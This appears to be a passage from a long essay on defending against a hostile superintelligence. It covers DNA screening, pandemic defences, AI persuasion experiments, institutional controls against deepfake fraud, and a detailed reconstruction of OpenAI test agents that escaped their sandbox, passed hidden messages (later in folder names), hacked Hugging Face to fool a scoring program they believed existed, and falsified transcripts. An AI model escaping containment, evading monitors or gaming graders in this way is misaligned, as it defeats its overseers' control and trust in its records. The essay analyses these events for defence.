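This is a good example of class-level learning. The defenders saw one attack, which they had devised themselves, and built a defence that also worked against variants of dozens of other proteins. The defence worked better than the attempts to train KataGo against cyclic attacks, though the conditions were much easier. No opponent was adapting to each repair, and nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked, since the team never made any of them. The defence has also hardly been tested against real attackers, since Science News quotes James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, as saying that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins.

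An attacker who picked variants blindly would almost always trigger an alarm on the first order, but one who already knew which variants passed would not. The 3% could therefore matter more than it seems to, so the team put its sequences and test results behind a review process.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test, in which the software was given only pieces of each redesigned sequence. Two of the four tools did well unchanged, and new versions of the other two did better than the old ones. Laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggests that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that still works and is different enough to escape the revised screening. But Wittmann and colleagues warn that the software would fail against a working protein that barely resembled any known one. Tools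 that screen sequences by predicted function instead of resemblance are not yet ready for use.

Screening tools look for similarity to known dangers, so they need a list of those dangers, whereas filters do not. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a limited test for the listed dangers and their close relatives. A filter can catch an unfamiliar particle because every airborne particle has to move through the air, but dangerous proteins have no common property that software can read directly from their sequences.

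Screening companies have dealt with this before by moving their comparison closer to what makes a protein dangerous. They once compared only DNA, but different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so they began to compare proteins too. Recognising paraphrases was a further step, and predicting function would be another. Each step also makes false alarms harder to avoid. *Red-teaming as an imperative* reports that even with a standard program for finding similar sequences, about a third of the results wrongly suggested a link to a pathogen or toxin. None of these comparisons help when an attacker buys from one of the companies that don't screen orders. Checking who the customer is may help with an unknown protein, since it doesn't depend on what the DNA does.

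### Buterin's arithmetic

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases a dozen pathogens that spread quietly to almost everyone and kill only when it triggers them. Vitalik Buterin argued in July 2025 that defences that already exist or are being developed make such an attack unlikely to succeed so completely. He guesses that better air quality could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20.

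An epidemic shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases, and each person with it infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Buterin says that his defences would stop even measles from spreading. That is true if they reduce transmission by a factor of 20, and just about true at a factor of 18. At a factor of 10, each person with measles would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and the epidemic would grow, though far more slowly.

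Buterin's factors also depend on how widely people adopt the defences. The formula for treated rooms implies that air cleaning can divide transmission by 4 only if at least three-quarters of transmission happens in those rooms, however good the lamps are. The factor of 3 requires a test that recognises the infection. Without such a test, the other two defences divide transmission by 6, which would stop a typical influenza but not measles. Buterin calls his argument speculative, and his figures are best read as a target. The care-home results fall far short of establishing any of them.

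He doesn't claim that people would come through such an attack unharmed. His point is that an AI which already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. He names three conditions for the defences to work:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The AI can't disable everyone's defences by hacking them.
- It can't persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves.

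The four defences depend on the second condition to different degrees. A respirator has no software, a lamp may have a controller that somebody could switch off remotely, and monitoring and DNA screening consist largely of software and databases. A cautious defender might therefore want the simple, passive defences even if the more complex ones performed better in tests.

### Kokotajlo's replies

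Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory and lead to a messy war instead, but he doesn't think they would stop the AI from winning in the end. Even if France kept its electricity and networks running, it would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. This also weakens the argument from deterrence, because an AI that expected to win the messy war might not be deterred much by the risk that a clean strike would fail.

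Kokotajlo and Buterin also disagree about what kind of defence to prefer. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves, so that the world is less vulnerable whoever attacks it. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it's possible. But societies can't give everyone body armour, so they deal with murder by catching murderers, and he thinks superintelligence is a similar case. He would put most of the effort into making sure that the most powerful AI systems are trustworthy.

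Whether these defences work depends largely on who would install the lamps and sensors. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install them in the world's buildings. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business by then, so the only AI able to do the work might be the attacker. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he thinks making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, adds that several untrustworthy AIs might cooperate against people instead of competing.

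Tom Davidson makes the best reply to this. He argues that physical infrastructure takes years to build, for attackers and defenders alike, so a trustworthy AI six months behind might still have time to help. The estimates on both sides of this debate depend on how quickly an AI could use its intelligence to build factories, and evidence about lamps and filters has little bearing on that.

### Slow infections, other routes and late starts

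HIV spread among people for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981. It usually causes no obvious illness for years. It spreads through blood, sex and birth, so clean air would have made no difference. But once doctors knew who was falling ill, they could infer how it spread. In March 1983, two months before anybody published a description of the virus, American health officials advised people at high risk not to give blood. The channel reply worked, but only after a very long *D*, the time before anyone noticed. Regular sequencing of blood samples might have shortened it, if somebody had looked into an unfamiliar virus in people who mostly seemed well.

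Other routes of infection need their own defences, and some already exist. Chlorinating drinking water and cooking food thoroughly kill most germs without anyone having to identify them. Mosquito nets stop the insects whatever they carry. Buterin concedes that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized drones or *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. He expects people to find ways to defend against both, and thinks that neither could produce a sudden, clean victory. An air filter would stop airborne mirror bacteria as well as it stops ordinary ones, but it wouldn't affect those growing in the soil.

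Cost is another obstacle. The Danish home with lamps in its bedrooms needed about 96 of them for 89 residents, according to Kristensen and colleagues. At that density, a country of fifty million people would need more than fifty million lamps, not counting those for offices, schools and trains. Respirators are much cheaper to stockpile, but people have to wear them. Air cleaning might pay for part of itself by preventing colds and influenza, so a government wouldn't have to justify the whole expense by a catastrophe that may never happen.

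In the condition *E* + *B* < *N*, these defences can reduce *E*, the time needed to learn about the attack, almost to zero. They reduce *B*, the time needed to build the defence, much less. The DNA companies could close their gap in two weeks because they already had software checking incoming orders. A city without lamps or respirators would have to make, buy and install them during the epidemic, in competition with every other city. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, expects that fewer than 1% of people would have prepared, and that an attacker could find out who they were.

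## Persuasion and the rules of institutions

Buterin's defences against a pandemic depend partly on the AI being unable to persuade people that the defences are unnecessary. If it talked a city council out of buying germ-killing lamps, the lamps couldn't protect the city, however well they worked. In item 36 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also says persuasion is where he most expects people to lose to something they couldn't explain. In item 10, he says a much smarter AI could probably escape human control if people merely looked at its outputs.

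No organisation can completely block attacks that work by persuading people, because every organisation has to act on what people tell it. But an organisation can limit what one persuaded person can do. How much protection that gives depends partly on how AI persuades people, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group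 that had no persuasive conversation.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

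Each additional checkable factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had already trained for conversation.

Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But its persuasive advantage doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told another model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

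The researchers also trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. This selector could have favoured any odd phrasing that worked, even if nobody understood why. It raised the effect of one small model from about six points to nine. Across the models where it helped most, the replies it chose contained more factual claims. But all the candidates came from language models that had learned from human writing, so the selector had little chance of finding a technique that no human uses.

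### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who were good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. These groups included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers, professional fundraisers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

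| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

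Most of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly, and the AI still led by about four points. Professional Go players had learned a good deal from similar access to Leela Zero. The debaters may have understood the lesson just as well, but they couldn't type fast enough to use it. Before coaching, their replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

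The researchers then limited an AI to the debaters' length and pace. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Because the researchers assigned participants at random, this is strong evidence that the AI's lead came from how much it could write and how quickly. The evidence that factual claims caused the persuasion is weaker. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across thirteen groups of conversations, but a shorter message also contains less of everything else. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, one of them might suit the listener, or a long list might simply look like a strong case.

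In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

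### Whether the methods are familiar

So far, superhuman persuasion looks like an ordinary human technique used faster than any human could. Any debater who read the transcripts would recognise it. The 2025 paper had already suggested that AI might beat elite persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly.

The experiments also required little of the participants. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's view of a tax policy doesn't test that prediction, and getting someone to give away part of a £1 bonus barely does. An attacker might need to persuade an engineer to betray her employer, and nobody has measured whether the AI's advantage extends to requests like that.

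But we can't learn much about unfamiliar methods from the experiments, because the researchers weren't looking for them. In the political conversations of 2026, they told every AI persuader to argue with information, since this had worked best before. They counted claims because they knew how to. If some rhythm or sequence of topics also had an effect, it could be hidden in the variation that the number of claims didn't explain.

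Today's models also learned to persuade mainly by imitating people. AlphaGo found moves that no human would have played because it could play itself millions of times and keep whatever won. An AI learning to persuade this way would need to make a similar number of attempts on real people and find out which ones worked. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can choose among many drafts, never tires, and can adjust its approach using what it learns from everyone else it talks to. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so a company that trained its AI on whether users changed their minds could provide these attempts. The AI might then learn something that worked without anyone being able to say why, like the long wins in a chess endgame table.

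Yudkowsky's own examples don't support a claim that strong. Optical illusions and afterimages work on nearly everyone, but they don't make people do anything. Psychosis and mania change people's behaviour drastically, but nobody knows how to bring them on in a chosen stranger and then steer what that person does. An attacker would need something as reliable as an illusion, as powerful as psychosis, and precise enough to steer what a person does. Psychologists are a long way from ruling this out, but the known weaknesses of the mind give little reason to expect it.

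In 2002 Yudkowsky ran a small test. He played a confined AI in text conversations with two people who had said that nothing could persuade them to release it, and both released it. He later played three more games and lost two. He has kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't explain how he won, though he must have used methods available to a human. Each gatekeeper was also an unusually easy target, because they were alone and could release the AI just by saying so.

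### Rules that don't depend on spotting manipulation

Institutions have long experience of employees who can be bribed, threatened or fooled. Their usual protections restrict what a single decision can do:

- *Two-person approval* means that nobody can authorise an important action alone. American missile crews, for example, need two officers to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach.
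- *Separation of duties* gives different steps to different people, so that whoever orders a payment can't also send it or keep the accounts.
- *Confirmation through a second route* requires the person who receives a request to check it by a means that the requester didn't supply.
- A *waiting period* puts time between a decision and its effect.
- A *spending limit* caps the damage from a decision that turns out to be wrong.

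None of these rules requires anyone to notice the manipulation, which matters because people are bad at noticing it. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

The collapse of Barings, a British bank, shows what such rules can do. Its trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million in Singapore, largely by betting on Japanese share prices, before the bank failed in February 1995. He could hide the losses because he also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. A clerk who reported to someone else could have exposed him by comparing the accounts with the exchange's statements, without understanding his trading strategy.

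The persuasion experiments also give an idea of how long a waiting period would have to be. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the later study, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If decisions followed the same pattern, waiting overnight would achieve little, but a month's delay would remove more than half of the average effect. The decision-maker would have to stay away from the AI during the delay, because it could otherwise persuade them again.

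An institution could also limit how much an AI adviser writes and how fast it replies. In the experiments, these limits brought the AI down to the level of a coached elite debater, who would still be a formidable adviser. They would do nothing against a method that needed only a few words.

### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’* that the message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first (Fortune, 2024), but put his doubts aside after joining a video call.

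On the call, the employee saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. By his account in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the officer mostly gave instructions about investments and transfers, then ended the meeting in a hurry. Everyone else on the call was a *deepfake*, an imitation generated by AI. Over a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million (South China Morning Post gives the sequence).

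The fake wasn't very sophisticated. The police believed that the fraudsters had prerecorded the meeting using public videos of the officer, so the employee never really interacted with anyone on the screen. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature, the fraudsters gave the remaining instructions by instant message. Some of the police's later advice was about how to catch such fakes, such as by asking the caller to turn his head and watching for anything odd. This would probably have worked on a recording, but it becomes less useful as live fakes improve.

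Confirmation through a second route would have stopped the transfers, however good the fake was. The employee could have telephoned the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own directory, and the real officer would have said that he knew nothing about it. The fraud came to light through a check of this kind, but only after the money had gone. The Macao Government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* says that staff realised what had happened only when they communicated with headquarters.

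The other controls would have been less certain to work. A second approver might have joined the same call and believed it too. A waiting period would have helped only if somebody had used the time to check. The average transfer was about HK$13 million, so the fraudsters could have got around a limit of HK$10 million per payment by asking for more payments. A weekly limit on the total sent to new accounts would have reduced the loss but not prevented it.

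The second-route check also has to be compulsory, because an employee who believes that a deal is secret will think he has good reason not to call anyone. If the payment system blocks the transfer until headquarters confirms the order separately, he can't send the money even if he is completely convinced. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum in *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the fraudsters hadn't compromised any of the company's systems. They relied entirely on deceiving people, and a payment rule like this would have stopped them from getting the money that way.

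### When the attacker persuades every approver

Later frauds have aimed at the checks themselves. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the head of the bank's parent company and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller then confirmed the request in the voice of a senior lawyer, which the fraudsters had cloned with AI. According to Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, which relays a Reuters report, the chairman asked the finance department to make the transfers, and the bank sent about €95 million abroad. Authorities have recovered just over half of the money.

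Fideuram appeared to have two controls. The lawyer's call looked like a second route, but the fraudsters had supplied it. The finance department was separate from the chairman, but the order it received from him was genuine, because he had been deceived himself. Checking that the order was genuine wouldn't have helped; somebody had to telephone the head of the parent company.

Separation of duties worked better at a New York investment firm in October 2024. Ynetnews' *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* reports that an employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million to fraudsters posing as the chief executive and a lawyer, but the operations department stopped it at the last moment. American prosecutors attribute the attempt to a network that allegedly stole more than $129 million. Freedom Bunker's *‘Super Intelligence’ Fraud Ring Impersonated CEOs And Lawyers To Steal $129 Million* (2026) reports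 that one defendant's script included language to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. If the allegation is true, the fraudsters saw such conversations as a threat.

A little arithmetic shows how far more approvers can help. Suppose that with probability *c* an attacker has a story so good that it deceives everybody, and that otherwise it deceives each approver independently with probability *q*. The chance of deceiving all *n* approvers is

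*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

If *c* is 10% and *q* is 30%, one approver fails 37% of the time, two both fail 18% of the time, and three all fail 12% of the time. Adding more approvers cannot bring the failure rate below 10%. To reduce *c*, the institution needs approvers who depend on different evidence, such as one who hears the argument and another who sees only the accounts.

Pessimists can say that a superintelligence would have a very high *c*. It could also try many institutions. According to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), the alleged fraudsters targeted thousands of companies. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of success against each of a thousand institutions, the chance that all of them hold out is about one in 23,000. A thief would get some successful thefts this way, but a single success might be enough for an AI that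 needs only one laboratory to make a dangerous virus.

Each attempt can also expose the attacker. An approver who isn't convinced can warn everyone else, as long as the institutions share warnings quickly. A method that works on most people is therefore risky for an attacker to use against a committee, unless it works on nearly everyone. The attacker would also have to reach every member, and some may not read messages from strangers.

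### Changing the rules

An attacker that can't get past a rule may be able to have the rule removed. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The constitution required a two-thirds majority for such a change, and Hitler got it by familiar means. His government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, his stormtroopers surrounded the others, and he had made promises to the Catholic Centre Party. The safeguard failed even though the deputies could see what he was doing.

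Institutions also stop enforcing rules that seem to cost them money. In 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson shouldn't run both the trading and the accounts, but managers left him in charge of both while he was reporting enormous profits. An AI that made a company very profitable could have the same effect without trying to persuade anyone, because its managers would come up with their own reasons to trust it.

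The usual protection is to make rules about safety harder to change than other rules. The American constitution, for example, requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states to approve an amendment, and only 27 have passed in more than two centuries. A persuader would have to win over many separate bodies and keep them convinced for long enough to vote. Companies could do something similar by giving an outside body a veto over changes to their controls. But then they couldn't quickly correct a bad rule, and an attacker might exploit that by creating an emergency in which the rules do harm.

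### Influence spread over many decisions

Approvals and waiting periods apply to decisions that somebody has recognised as important, so an adviser can avoid them by influencing decisions that seem minor. Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922. The job involved a lot of paperwork and gave him influence over appointments throughout the party, most of which looked routine individually. Lenin proposed removing him in January 1923, but the party's leaders kept him in the post, and by the end of the decade he had defeated all his rivals.

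An AI that drafts reports and ranks job applicants for a government could have influence of this kind. It wouldn't need to be extraordinarily persuasive, because most of its recommendations would be sensible and busy officials would accept them. It would also talk to the same people every day, so it wouldn't matter much that the effect of its arguments fades. Hackenburg and colleagues have not yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

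Institutions can look for such influence without knowing how it works. They could withhold the AI's advice from a random half of similar decisions and compare the results, much as Snow compared neighbours who drank different water. Suppose officials would choose a certain kind of supplier 50% of the time without the advice and 53% of the time with it. With 1,000 decisions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three percentage points between the two halves, enough to hide the AI's influence, but with 10,000 that would fall to about one point and the influence would be noticeable.

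This makes slow influence risky for an AI that has to bias many decisions to get what it wants. Companies also replace their models often, sometimes within months, so a ten-year plan would need the cooperation of later models. But the comparison works only if officials have recorded the outcome that the AI is changing. An AI that cared about only three appointments out of 10,000 decisions could give honest advice on all the others, and no statistical test would detect its influence on those three.

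## Reconstructing attacks by AI systems, and using AI to explain them

A comparison of outcomes won't expose an AI that biases three decisions out of 10,000, but a record of what the AI wrote while making them might. Many AI systems now reason in writing before they act, and their developers can keep this reasoning and a log of every action. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, hacked another company. Investigators could read much of what the agents had written during the attack.

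### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on a closed test environment to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got out on 8 July through a service that supplied them with software packages. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

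Hugging Face caught the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose system it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and traced the intrusion to a malicious dataset.

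OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. An alarm the day before had led its staff to a store of stolen passwords and keys, including some for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these while dealing with its own break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Hugging Face had therefore found out how the intruders got in and locked them out a week before anyone could tell it who they were.

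### Reading the attackers' reasoning

Finding out why the agents did it took longer and required records that only OpenAI had. OpenAI used AI to review reasoning and actions from millions of training and test runs. It also let in two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published it on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details, but they say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions.

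They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left for one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages in the package service, and about 700 of those later joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Using that flaw was impossible for many tasks. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reported in July that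 the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from its own logs. An investigator who assumed the attackers understood their situation would have looked for something valuable they had taken, and would not have guessed that they were trying to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. The false belief appeared only in the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another.

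The two accounts of the motive differ less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. It found some interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence that the agents were trying to pass the test is much stronger than the evidence about what they hoped to find.

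OpenAI also looked for a cause in the agents' training. It found, for example, that an agent asked to recreate a hidden software library had broken into where it was stored and copied it. The training process rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs that helped produce the main model in the attack, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. This explanation is plausible, but it is OpenAI's account of its own training, and the outside investigators weren't asked to examine it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

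One of OpenAI's findings doesn't depend on reading the agents' reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. John Snow used the same kind of comparison to find the source of cholera. The finding suggests that OpenAI could have prevented much of the trouble by removing these unsolved tasks.

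### Missing and altered records

The transcripts that OpenAI first provided were very incomplete. By their second visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, they took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

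It then supplied a much wider set. This time the investigators traced all but one of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would produce a result that good only about 4% of the time. The test is useful because it works even if nobody understands the messages. It doesn't cover messages that agents sent in other ways, and the investigators found that some agents had done this, though apparently not many.

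The agents had also falsified some of the records. They expected a scoring program to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a different result from the one the computer had produced. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, but an earlier search for deception had missed them, and the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. They reason that if some agents had learned to falsify a record without a trace, others would probably have left partly successful attempts, and the investigators found none.

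OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave to the outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing, at least for the transcripts they used, because they describe specific examples.

Despite all this tampering, the agents were easy to investigate in one respect, because they discussed their tricks openly in their reasoning. They were trying to fool a program and very rarely wrote about deceiving people. An attacker that expected a human investigation would have every reason to start by disguising its reasoning. It might also run on computers that the investigators couldn't reach, whereas these agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, which kept their transcripts. Nor was any of these agents a superintelligence.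 We can therefore infer little from this investigation's success about how people would fare against a superintelligence that was hiding from them.

Even with these advantages, the investigators couldn't explain everything. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI had locked the main model away after the incident, so the investigators also couldn't experiment on it, as professional Go players could by trying any position they liked on Leela Zero. They had only the record of what the model had already done.

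### Late discoveries and narrow repairs

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm to the same behaviour in ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

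On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overwhelmed the package service, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the service with a clean copy, blocked the routes they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names rather than in files.

OpenAI had blocked one method but left the channel open. Agents can communicate through any shared service if one of them can change something that another can see. On 20 July OpenAI cut its test environment off from the package service and, at first, from all outside connections. This blunt measure also affected other research, but OpenAI could take it more than five weeks before anyone published a full explanation of the attack.

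The attack also led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, and it told the organisations on 27 July. The models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

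At least twelve weeks passed between the earliest incident and its discovery, but the review took only a day to find all three incidents. As with the stolen Microsoft key, most of the delay came before anyone noticed. Anthropic already had the transcripts, so it could have found the April incident that month if it had looked.

Anthropic's incidents and the attack on Hugging Face show that a company can have a complete description of an attack for months without anyone reading it. Agents produce more text than people can read, so AI increasingly has to read it all. These incidents don't suggest that AI attacks are already too strange to understand.

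### AI as the defenders' analyst

Most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were extremely long, often many millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. Suppose they averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read 1,300 of them.

Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, worked out when each action happened, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators say an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

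They also say that the analysts had much worse judgment than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent, for example, had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The first analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that even that account might be too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

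Some of an AI analyst's claims are much easier to check than others. If it reports that a certain agent wrote a certain message, it can cite the line in the transcript, and a person can confirm in minutes what might have taken years to find. But no single line can confirm a report that agents hardly ever tried to deceive people. That report is only as reliable as the search behind it, and an incompetent or dishonest analyst could report the same thing. Unfortunately, the most reassuring findings about an attack are usually hard to check in this way.

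Two analysts can test such a claim by searching separately and comparing their results. Suppose one finds 40 cases of deception and the other finds 30, with 20 cases on both lists. The first analyst found two-thirds of the second's cases, so if the searches were independent, the first analyst's 40 cases are probably about two-thirds of the total, or 60. Together they have found 50, which leaves about ten that both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

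The estimate is too low if the analysts share blind spots. If there were another hundred cases that neither could recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 60. Two copies of one model could easily share blind spots, as could two models trained on similar data.

### Checking a defence without understanding it

Defenders could rely less on an AI's honesty if it gave them something they could check. Mathematics offers the clearest example. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A reader who trusts the checking program can accept a Lean proof without understanding it or trusting the model that wrote it.

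An AI could give defenders a new network design and a proof that the design blocks a whole class of attacks, and they could check the proof in the same way.

As with the microkernel seL4, though, the proof would be about a model of the network, and the checking program can't compare the model with the real network. Theorems about whole numbers don't have this problem, because the definitions determine what the numbers are. Suppose that in early July an AI had given OpenAI a proof that no agent could send another a message through the package service, and that the proof defined a message as the contents of a file. Every step could have been correct, and the agents would still have communicated through folder names.

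People therefore have to judge whether the definitions cover everything that matters, and past attacks can help them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also passed messages in labels attached to files and in requests for web pages with invented names. Anyone who had seen all these methods would probably define a message as any change by one agent that another can detect, instead of listing methods. A proof based on that definition would be much harder to produce, but it would cover methods that nobody had seen yet.

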